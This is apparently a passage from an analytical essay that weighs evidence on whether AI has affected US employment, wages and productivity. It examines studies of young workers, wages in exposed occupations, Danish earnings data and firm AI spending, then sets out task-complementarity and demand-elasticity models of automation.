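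| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

With all three adjustments, neither estimate differs significantly from zero. A critic could conclude that there is a general problem with graduate jobs. For example, students who spent part of their education at home during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have noticed. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell, and the job's exposure made little difference.

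Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove some of the effect they are trying to measure. They treat the figures with and without the adjustment as two ends of a range, about 9 to 18 points in their preferred sample. They also point out that in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The same split appears among workers up to age 30, and poor schooling during the pandemic can't easily explain it.

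Both sides have a point, and the data make it hard to choose between them. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so that group has no graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. The upper end of the range also slightly overstates AI's effect, because it rests on the assumption that nothing else hurt graduates after 2022.

### How much to attribute to AI

The best evidence for an AI effect is that young people do worst in jobs where Claude users automate tasks, a pattern that interest rates and remote work give no particular reason to expect. The differences between states also fit. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least in the states that use it least. But states that took up AI early may also have more technology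 firms and more remote work, and jobs that are easy to automate with Claude may also be easy to automate with older software or to move abroad.

AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in exposed office jobs, on top of a slump that would have hurt them anyway. The Stanford economists don't go that far, describing their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and making no causal estimate. McCrory's caution about the cause is therefore reasonable, but his broader statement that he sees no significant impact on the labor market is harder to defend than his narrower one about unemployment.

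A recovery in hiring would help show whether the slump or AI is holding back beginners in exposed jobs. If the slump is the cause, they should catch up once employers start recruiting again, but if AI is the cause, they should stay behind. Ahn and Carollo saw hiring of exposed workers begin to pick up in the first half of 2026, yet the gap at ages 22 to 25 was still widening in June. Both can be true if employers were mainly hiring experienced people. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the ADP figures, that July employment was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.3 percent.

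## Wages, headcount and productivity in other studies

McCrory's broader statement that AI has had no significant impact on the US labor market also covers pay, the number of people firms employ and the mix of jobs. Most studies of these outcomes support it, though some could easily miss a moderate effect. The most direct challenge is a July 2026 paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. It reports lower wages in exposed jobs, but its own tables indicate a much smaller effect than its headline does.

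### Wages in the most exposed jobs

Employers can profit from AI without dismissing anyone if they hold down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) looked for evidence of this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, using the exposure scores that Massenkoff and McCrory published in March. They matched the scores to 321 occupations in a federal survey of employers and compared average inflation-adjusted wages from 2015 to 2025, counting an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5.

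One study reports that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed jobs after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The reduction was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and statistically insignificant in the highest-paid quarter. It concludes that firms are capturing AI's productivity gains through lower pay, which costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

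"Wage growth" is a confusing label for this result. Edlich and Slok compared average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022, then subtracted the change in pay in other jobs. The 6.7 percent is therefore a single gap in pay, not a yearly slowdown.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations score at least 0.5, and customer service representatives make up nearly half of the workers in them. With so few occupations, the result depends heavily on the cutoff. When Edlich and Slok lower it to 0.4, the loss shrinks to 1.9 percent. When they raise it to 0.6, the loss is 1.7 percent and no longer significant. They write that the main result is between these two estimates, but it is more than three times as large as either.

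Their appendix lists what happened to each occupation between 2022 and 2024. The table shows the six largest of the 11 highly exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Real wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | +2.6% | −5.3% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +2.1% | +7.8% |
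| Wholesale sales representatives | 0.63 | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| Financial analysts | 0.57 | −0.2% | +16.9% |
| Average of all 321 occupations | 0.17 | +0.4% | +1.5% |

Across the 11 occupations, real wages fell by an average of 0.9 percent, only 1.3 points worse than the average for all 321 occupations. Weighted by employment, they rose about 0.8 percent. Wages rose for data entry keyers and customer service representatives, who are among the lower-paid exposed workers, and fell most for programmers. This pattern doesn't fit well with a loss concentrated among low earners.

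The 6.7 percent could be so much larger because pay in these jobs was already falling behind before 2022, in which case ChatGPT didn't start the decline. Another possible reason is that 6.7 percent is the predicted loss for a job that goes from an exposure score of 0 to a score of 1. Edlich and Slok say they compared high-exposure jobs with low-exposure ones, but they also report an estimate for blue-collar work, which contains no high-exposure jobs. They could only have made that estimate with the exposure score itself. If so, the loss for the 11 occupations would be about 3 percent, because they score about 0.47 higher than the rest on average.

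The most striking figure, a 24.3 percent loss for service workers, has the weakest support. Edlich and Slok urge caution because the sample is small. Their examples of affected workers are childcare workers, waiters and police officers, but childcare workers have an exposure score of 0.01. Of the 11 highly exposed jobs, only medical transcriptionist would normally count as a service occupation, and its real wage fell by 1.5 percent between 2022 and 2024.

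The wage survey is also poorly suited to this use. In *OEWS Wages*, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) discourages comparisons between years because the survey's methods change. An occupation's average wage can also change because different people hold the jobs. If a company stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even though nobody got a raise, which would hide some of the harm Edlich and Slok were looking for.

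The employment result is too imprecise to support the claim that firms cut pay instead of staff. The estimate is a fall of about 6 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 10 percent.

A pay loss would be consistent with Anthropic's finding that exposed workers earn more than others, because well-paid workers can still earn less than they used to. The workers in the 11 occupations are also a different group from Anthropic's exposed workers. They make up less than 4 percent of all workers, and many of them are modestly paid.

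Slok is Apollo's chief economist and one of the two economists whom Amodei credited with his idea about automating 90 percent of a job. Apollo notes that it may hold investments related to the paper's subject, and investors might welcome the news that firms are keeping AI's gains. But the paper shows no sign of a deliberate slant, and anyone can check its conclusions against the appendix. Apollo (2026) warned clients in a 7 July commentary that there was no consensus on what exposure to AI means, and the same caution applies to the paper.

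Other US evidence on pay is mixed. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, found that exposed workers gained on average relative to others, particularly in occupations where firms do their own AI research instead of buying finished products. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found worse results for new graduates. Among those with the most exposed majors, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13 percent lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A study of wages within occupations would miss that part of the loss. But the slump in technology hiring would have hurt many of these graduates even without AI.

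### Pay and hours in Denmark

The most precise evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers about AI to official earnings records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, office clerks and teachers. It compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

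Two years after the release, chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings, hourly wages or hours. The estimates are close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result also held for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at about the same rates as other workplaces.

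*Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version, ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The update makes a slightly more cautious claim about the size of any effect, but also finds that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupations. The earnings of users who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of these users to raise the average. The chatbot may not have caused their moves, since people who take up a new tool may already be more ambitious.

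Denmark is a reasonable place to look for early effects of AI. Firms there can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as in the United States, Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans, and most of the workers studied negotiate their pay every year. The study's main limitation for judging McCrory's claim is that its records end in December 2024, before companies began giving long tasks to AI agents.

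The comparison would also miss an effect that reached both users and non-users. If employers paid all office clerks less because a chatbot could replace any of them, clerks who never used one would lose as much as those who did. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but the decline was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Either something other than AI caused the decline, or firms cut back in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had started using it.

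The Danish and Apollo results could both be right, because Apollo compared occupations while the Danish study compared people within them. The Danish study deserves more weight because it tracks thousands of individuals over time and records whether they used AI, while Apollo's comparison covers 11 occupations.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, their share of employment would shrink. The Budget Lab at Yale University therefore tracks the occupational mix (the percentage of workers in each occupation). If programmers fell from 3 to 2 percent of all workers and nurses rose from 4 to 5 percent, 1 percent of the workforce would have changed occupations.

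The Budget Lab published its first results in October 2025, and a Brookings article by the same researchers described a broadly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the mix of jobs was changing, but not fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that people from highly exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer than before. The latest release, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of jobs had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

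McCrory makes a similar point in his essay, noting that workers aren't switching occupations faster than they used to, according to Peregian Digital Hub's summary. Both observations are evidence against large-scale displacement, but they provide little information about changes within a job. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that the activities people perform at work had recently shifted sharply, mostly within occupations. A stable mix of occupations can also hide differences between groups of workers. Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment grew faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly among people without a bachelor's degree.

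In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to hiring that never happened rather than to layoffs.

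The fall of 700,000 is more informative than the 1.5 million. The larger number assumes that the 2005 to 2019 trend would have continued to late 2026, but lower immigration and an aging population would have slowed job growth anyway. The fall is an actual drop in employment, but it begins just after the pandemic hiring boom, when many firms had more office staff than they needed. The researchers name that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes besides AI. Their report shows that office work has done worse than other work, while Yale's shows that the differences between occupations don't match differences in AI use.

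### Job advertisements

McCrory pointed to a rebound in advertisements for software jobs since May 2025. Programming is among the work people most often give to Claude, so if AI were simply replacing programmers, employers should be looking for fewer of them. A general recovery doesn't easily explain the rebound, because advertisements across all occupations were still falling for most of that time. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that total advertisements on the job site Indeed fell year on year for almost four years before the decline stopped in September 2026.

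The choice of starting date matters, though, because software hiring can recover from its 2025 low and still be far below its level during the boom. Revelio Labs compared job advertisements with their level in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and found that advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to those for the least exposed, mostly for junior positions.

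Job advertisements are also becoming a worse guide to hiring. Revelio Labs reports that the number of advertisements employers need to make each hire has been rising for six years, a trend that began before ChatGPT. The rebound is good evidence that employers still want software developers, but it doesn't show how many they hired or how experienced those people were.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

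An occupation can be exposed to AI even if employers aren't using it, so some economists look at firms' spending on AI instead. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company, to see when 21,559 American firms began buying AI. It links those records to Revelio's data on each firm's staff. Firms that spent heavily on AI employed about 10 percent more people two years later, and 12 percent more in entry-level jobs. Firms that spent lightly saw no significant change.

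One objection is that growing firms buy more of everything, including AI. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the heaviest spenders were smaller companies that may have been expanding anyway. A reader of the newsletter Big Technology similarly wrote that the sample "picks the winners before the AI does anything".

Revelio's own figures support this objection. Its tracker, which identifies AI adopters by their job advertisements instead of their spending, shows that their headcount grew 27 percent more than other firms' did. But the adopters were growing faster before they adopted AI. The gains were 31 percent for senior staff and 6 percent for juniors.

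The amounts are also small. Heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, compared with $2.78 for light spenders, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. That is about $400 a year, which might pay for a chatbot subscription for each employee but not for software that could replace them. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that their firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The survey probably covers more kinds of spending and gives large firms more weight. Still, the gap suggests that Ramp's "high-intensity" firms did not spend especially heavily by 2026 standards, and what happened to their staff may be a poor guide to what happens when firms automate whole jobs.

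The study makes it seem less likely that firms generally start shrinking as soon as they adopt AI. The Danish workplaces didn't shrink either. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) recall that American executives had reported little effect on employment or productivity by February, although the same executives expected AI to reduce headcount over the next three years.

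Some companies do blame AI when they announce layoffs. SIEPR is somewhat skeptical of these statements, because firms may be freeing up cash to invest in AI or undoing pandemic overhiring. Blaming AI also makes an executive sound more forward-looking than admitting to overhiring. The brief also reports that human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and in vacancies that firms choose not to fill.

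### Why faster productivity growth doesn't identify AI

McCrory cited a rise in labor productivity growth from 1.6 to 2.0 percent a year. Over four years, that adds up to about 1.6 percent more output per hour than at the earlier rate. Gains in total factor productivity (TFP) were weaker.

Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of extra labor and extra capital, such as machines, software and buildings, from output growth:

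TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × growth in hours)

The shares are the portions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. If output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, labor productivity grows by 2 percent, which is output growth minus growth in hours. If capital's share is 40 percent, TFP grows by 3 − (0.4 × 4) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.8 percent. The other 1.2 points of labor productivity growth come from an increase in capital per hour worked.

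If AI lets people produce more with the same equipment and hours, it should raise TFP. But TFP is whatever the other terms don't explain, so it also includes better management, measurement errors and changes in how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that removes the last of these. That version grew by only 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Philip Luck wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank where he directs the economics program.

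Luck uses different years from McCrory and finds a larger acceleration in productivity growth, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. He attributes this to firms adding far fewer hours of work, not to technology. Output grew at about its earlier pace, whereas in the internet boom of the late 1990s it sped up from about 3 to 5 percent a year.

His explanation is labor hoarding. Many firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return. When they later let staff numbers fall gradually, output per hour rose without any new technology. Growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had hoarded the most labor. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on Claude conversations, predicted in which industries growth in hours would slow or productivity would accelerate.

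McCrory says that sectors with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth. That doesn't necessarily contradict Luck, who asked where growth had sped up. Software companies, for example, might lead in both AI adoption and productivity growth because their productivity was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. Luck's industry data stop in 2024, so they can't rule out a contribution from AI since then, and he accepts that AI may have large effects within individual firms.

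Steady unemployment is reassuring only if AI was already having a large enough effect on the economy by mid-2026, and Luck's findings are a further reason to doubt that it was. Even if AI had caused the faster productivity growth, that wouldn't show that it complements workers. Output per hour rises when AI helps an accountant serve more clients, and also when a firm serves the same clients with fewer accountants. Distinguishing the two requires data on employment and pay as well.

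### Which outcomes show an effect

Among measures other than unemployment, the clearest signs of harm are in new graduates' earnings and advertisements for junior jobs. For the other measures, the studies either find no clear effect or disagree with each other.

| Outcome | Effect visible? | Where studies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in exposed jobs | Not clearly | Apollo finds a loss, Chequer and colleagues a gain, and the Danish study neither |
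| Earnings of graduates with exposed majors | Yes, lower at first | How much is due to AI and how much to the technology slump |
| Headcount at firms that use AI | No sign of shrinking | Ramp's heavy spenders grew, while Danish workplaces didn't change |
| Occupational mix | No link to AI use | Yale sees little disruption, but white-collar employment has fallen |
| Job advertisements | Yes, fewer for exposed junior roles | Software advertisements have recovered since 2025 but not necessarily to their 2022 level |
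| Productivity | Faster growth, but no clear link to AI | McCrory sees an early contribution from AI, and Luck sees labor hoarding |

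## Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

McCrory explains steady unemployment by what AI still can't do. He calls its abilities "stubbornly jagged", as Lichtenberg reports, meaning that it handles some of a job's tasks well and others badly, so a person has to do the rest. Economic theory partly supports him. Tasks that only people can do keep some people in work and can make each of them more productive, but the number of people an employer needs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

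### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that is hard to automate, because it limits the gain from automating the tasks around it. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied similar reasoning to AI and argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

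In Aghion and colleagues' model, an economy combines many tasks to produce its output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions, just as a carmaker needs four wheels for each engine and can't use extra wheels when it is short of engines. Between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps somewhat, but every task remains essential. At 1 or above, unlimited work on some tasks could raise total output without limit. Aghion and colleagues assume a value below 1.

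Suppose a legal case takes four hours of drafting and four hours with the client, so ten lawyers finish ten cases in an eight-hour day. If AI does all the drafting, the lawyers can spend all eight hours with clients and finish 20 cases. Better drafting software can't take them past 20, because they have no more hours for clients. More generally, if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, eliminating the cost of tasks that make up half of total costs can at most double output.

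At an elasticity of 0.5, output can quadruple at most, because plentiful drafting replaces some of the client time. A clear letter might save a meeting, for example. If AI makes a share s of the work free and the elasticity is σ (sigma), with σ below 1, the limit is

maximum output ÷ original output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

This formula assumes that people move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over theirs. The table shows the limits for s = 0.5 with and without that move.

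| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks | Freed workers leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | No increase |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

In the top row, the doubling comes entirely from lawyers spending more time with clients. The doubling is useful only if clients bring 20 cases a day. If they still bring 10, five lawyers can do all the work.

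Estimates of the elasticity differ. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 study. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2 if the other inputs stay fixed. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, though it describes substitution between capital and labor, not between tasks.

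The model also makes McCrory's description of AI as "labor-augmenting" precise. When tasks complement each other and machines are plentiful, automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks, which has the same effect on output as making each worker more productive. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. Workers did a shrinking share of the tasks but eventually earned about two-thirds of national income, because automated goods became so cheap that people spent little on them. With an elasticity above 1, automation would not augment labor in this way.

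Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models quality instead of quantity. The qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains what follows when AI takes over some of the tasks. Suppose a worker has four hours for four tasks, and an hour's work on a task produces a quality of 1. The product's quality is then 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does two of the tasks equally well, the worker can spend two hours on each of the others, and the result is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if AI's quality is only 0.8 on each of its tasks, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56.

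This "focus effect" can raise pay, because the worker's remaining tasks matter more to the result. But the example assumes that twice the time produces twice the quality, which is optimistic for many tasks. For example, a bookkeeper whose totals are already right gains nothing by checking them for another hour.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that average across a job's tasks overstate displacement when the tasks are complements. Anthropic's observed exposure measure is such an average, so a job can rank high on it but have little risk of displacement if AI does not do one essential task.

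### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone. The table shows average activity after developers adopted all three, relative to before.

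| Stage | Activity relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. If customers wanted no more software than before, a manager who looked only at commits might think 36 percent of the developers could do the work. The increase in releases implies that the company would still need 77 percent of them.

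Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. People often try new tools when they are busy, which could exaggerate the gains, so the researchers ran the same comparison for two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did.

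Releases vary in size, however. A team that still ships once a month but puts three times as many improvements into each version would show no gain in releases. The fall from 180 to 30 percent may therefore overstate how much human review and testing hold back output. The study also covers only public code, which excludes most of the software that companies write for themselves.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. They fitted it only to the autocomplete results and assumed it was the same at every stage, so it is only rough evidence that the stages complement each other. They also saw the bottleneck move. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while newer agents can prepare whole pull requests. If future tools also review and release software, more of the gain will reach the final product and fewer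 stages will depend on developers alone.

### Demand and the Jevons paradox

The number of people who keep their jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how much sales rise when the price falls. A 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 percent if e is 0.5, and by about 1.5 percent if e is 1.5.

Suppose that AI does a share s of a job's work at no cost, that people must still do the rest, and that the price falls in step with the labor needed. Each unit then takes 1 − s times as much labor and costs 1 − s times as much. At the lower price, customers buy (1 ÷ (1 − s))^e times as many units. Multiplying the number of units by the labor in each gives

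new employment ÷ old employment = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e − 1)

| Share of work automated | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5% | No change | +5% |
| 50% | −29% | No change | +41% |
| 90% | −68% | No change | +216% |

The bottom row tests Amodei's remark about automating 90 percent of a job. He is right that the workers who stay would be about ten times as productive, but everyone can stay only if customers buy at least ten times as much. If e is 0.5, customers buy about three times as much, and two-thirds of the workers lose their jobs. If e is 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as much, and employment roughly triples.

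Imas, whose idea Amodei was borrowing, states this condition explicitly. In his example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten each. The firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but it may hire more workers if customers want far more calculators at the lower price.

The hopeful case is a version of the Jevons paradox. When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, coal consumption soared because many new uses became worthwhile. Here the resource being used more efficiently is human labor, so the paradox requires e to be above 1. A boom in AI use would not by itself confirm the hopeful case, since companies could buy far more AI when it is cheap and still employ fewer people.

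The formula also overstates employment because it treats wages as the only cost. If wages are half of a firm's costs and the other costs per unit stay the same, automating 90 percent of the work lowers the price by only 45 percent. With e at 1.5, employment then falls by 75 percent instead of tripling, and e would have to be almost 4 to prevent any loss. A firm with little competition might not lower its price at all, in which case it would sell no more than before and need 90 percent fewer people for the work.

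How much demand grows when prices fall probably varies widely between occupations. Most households need one tax return a year, however cheap it is, but a company might want many more market analyses if each cost a tenth as much. Past responses to small price changes are a poor guide to how customers would respond to a 90 percent drop, which has been rare for professional work.

The early evidence for consumer software isn't encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months, a rough measure of use. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The rebound in advertisements for software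 jobs is more hopeful, and many developers write software that never appears in an app store.

The speed of automation matters because demand takes time to grow. Customers have to discover new uses, and firms have to redesign products and find buyers. If AI does 90 percent of the work, output must grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. That requires growth of 12 percent a year if the change takes 20 years, which a thriving industry might manage, but 58 percent a year if it takes five. Even an occupation that would eventually grow could therefore lose jobs for years first.

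A slow decline is also easier on the people already employed. With e at 0.5, the 68 percent fall in employment over ten years is 11 percent a year. A firm where 15 percent of staff leave each year anyway could cut that much by hiring fewer replacements. Over two years, the same fall is 44 percent a year, which means layoffs. Amodei's own warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies is therefore a good reason to doubt the hopeful version of his remark.

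### Easy tasks and expert tasks

AI can take over the same share of the work in two jobs, yet pay may rise in one and fall in the other. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the job did before.

A payroll clerk might spend half the day typing in timesheets, which almost anyone can do, and the other half applying tax rules, which requires a year of training. AI could automate either half.

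| | AI types in the timesheets | AI applies the tax rules |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining work | Tax rules | Timesheets |
| Who can do it | Only trained people | Almost anyone |
| Wages | Tend to rise | Tend to fall |
| Entry into the job | Harder | Easier |

When AI takes over a trained tax clerk's typing, the clerk can spend the whole day applying tax rules, which few others can do. Employers will pay more for that, but they have less reason to hire beginners, who used to earn a wage by typing while they learned the rules. When AI applies the tax rules instead, the clerk's training loses its value. More people can compete for the job, which holds down pay but lets in people who couldn't get the job before. Both cases could have the same exposure score of 50 percent.

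McCrory's description of AI as "skill-biased" matches the first case. So does the weak hiring of young people in exposed jobs, since beginners tend to get the simpler tasks. By the same argument, AI could help experienced workers and harm newcomers in the same occupation. That could eventually hurt employers too, because firms that stop training beginners will run short of experts.

Programming may partly fit both cases. Most people once couldn't enter the trade because they couldn't write code, and AI now supplies much of that skill. The surge in new apps suggests that publishing software has become easier. In the GitHub study, agents that write code under supervision also raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. But a developer who rarely posts public code isn't necessarily unskilled, and reviewing AI's work may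 take more expertise than writing simple code did.

How evenly AI affects a job's tasks also matters. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduces demand for workers less when its effects are concentrated in some of their tasks. This is possibly because, if AI takes over half of a job's tasks entirely, the worker can spend the freed time on the other half, where human work is still scarce. If AI instead halves the time every task takes, no part of the job becomes especially valuable.

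### When the argument fails

Weak links stop protecting a job once AI can do the last of them. On the same assumptions as before, automating 90 percent of a job makes a worker 10 times as productive, and automating 95 percent makes the worker 20 times as productive. At 100 percent, the firm doesn't need the worker. Productivity and perhaps pay could therefore peak shortly before the job disappears. A reader of Imas's article warned white-collar workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". McCrory's evidence of steady unemployment can't rule out such a sudden change.

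Imas thinks jobs with few tasks are in the most danger. Suppose automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that was the only task left, but if the worker has 19 other tasks, it still has to pay someone to do them. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, who combine seven or eight kinds of work. Truck drivers have low exposure to language models, so a test based on Claude use would not count them among the workers most at risk.

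McCrory observes that no job in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude, but partial automation can still eliminate jobs. If AI does 90 percent of the work of ten clerks and demand stays the same, one clerk can do the remaining work of all ten, leaving the other nine out of work.

Firms may also automate a task that people do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. Passing work back and forth between AI and a person can cost more than letting AI do several steps in a row, even if the person would do one of them better. Consistent with this, they found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. Being better than AI at a single step in the middle of an automated process therefore does little to keep that step from being automated.

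Writers disagree about how soon AI might automate the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and that the slow growth he predicts comes almost entirely from a low elasticity of substitution. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more general-purpose than Jones does. If that is right, the elasticity estimated from past machines, which could each do only a few things, is a poor guide to how long people will remain essential.

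If demand is inelastic, people would lose jobs in the automated occupation, but employment in the whole economy would not necessarily fall. In the example with 90 percent automation and e at 0.5, customers spend 68 percent less on the product and can spend the savings on other things. If people produce those things for similar wages, the extra spending can in time support as many jobs as the occupation lost. Unemployment can rise in the meantime, because the displaced workers may need new skills or have to move.

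This recovery depends on people doing the new work. Aghion and colleagues describe one theory that automation hasn't steadily reduced labor's share of income in the past because people invented new tasks about as quickly as machines took over old ones. If AI becomes the general substitute for labor that Amodei describes, it will do the new tasks too, and extra spending will buy more AI work instead of creating jobs. Weak links and strong demand for the product would then protect employment only if people remained cheaper than AI for some of the work.

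## What records of Claude use and Anthropic's own workplace show

McCrory's case for calling AI "skill-biased" and "labor-augmenting" rests mostly on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The records are fairly good evidence that people who understand a task get more out of Claude, but much weaker evidence about employment, because they cover conversations and not the people a user might otherwise have hired. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff bears more directly on employment. It found higher output per person and a shrinking share of juniors among new hires.

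### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers

Anthropic (2026) sampled a million chats and a million API records from one week in November 2025 for its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*. Claude then answered a fixed set of questions about each, including how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and how many to understand the reply. The two figures are strongly correlated, at about 0.93 both across 117 countries and across US states. McCrory cited this result in July as a sign that AI depends on its user's expertise, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay.

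The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it compares averages for whole countries and states, not individual users. It could also arise from the subject alone, since a question about contract law and any decent answer to it will both contain legal terms, whoever asks. Reading level also doesn't measure how good an answer is. A better test would give Claude the same problem in plain and expert wording and compare how useful the answers were.

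In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.87 between the education levels of prompts and replies in individual conversations. But the replies were on average about a year of education above the prompts, and 1.7 years above them when people asked for apps or websites.

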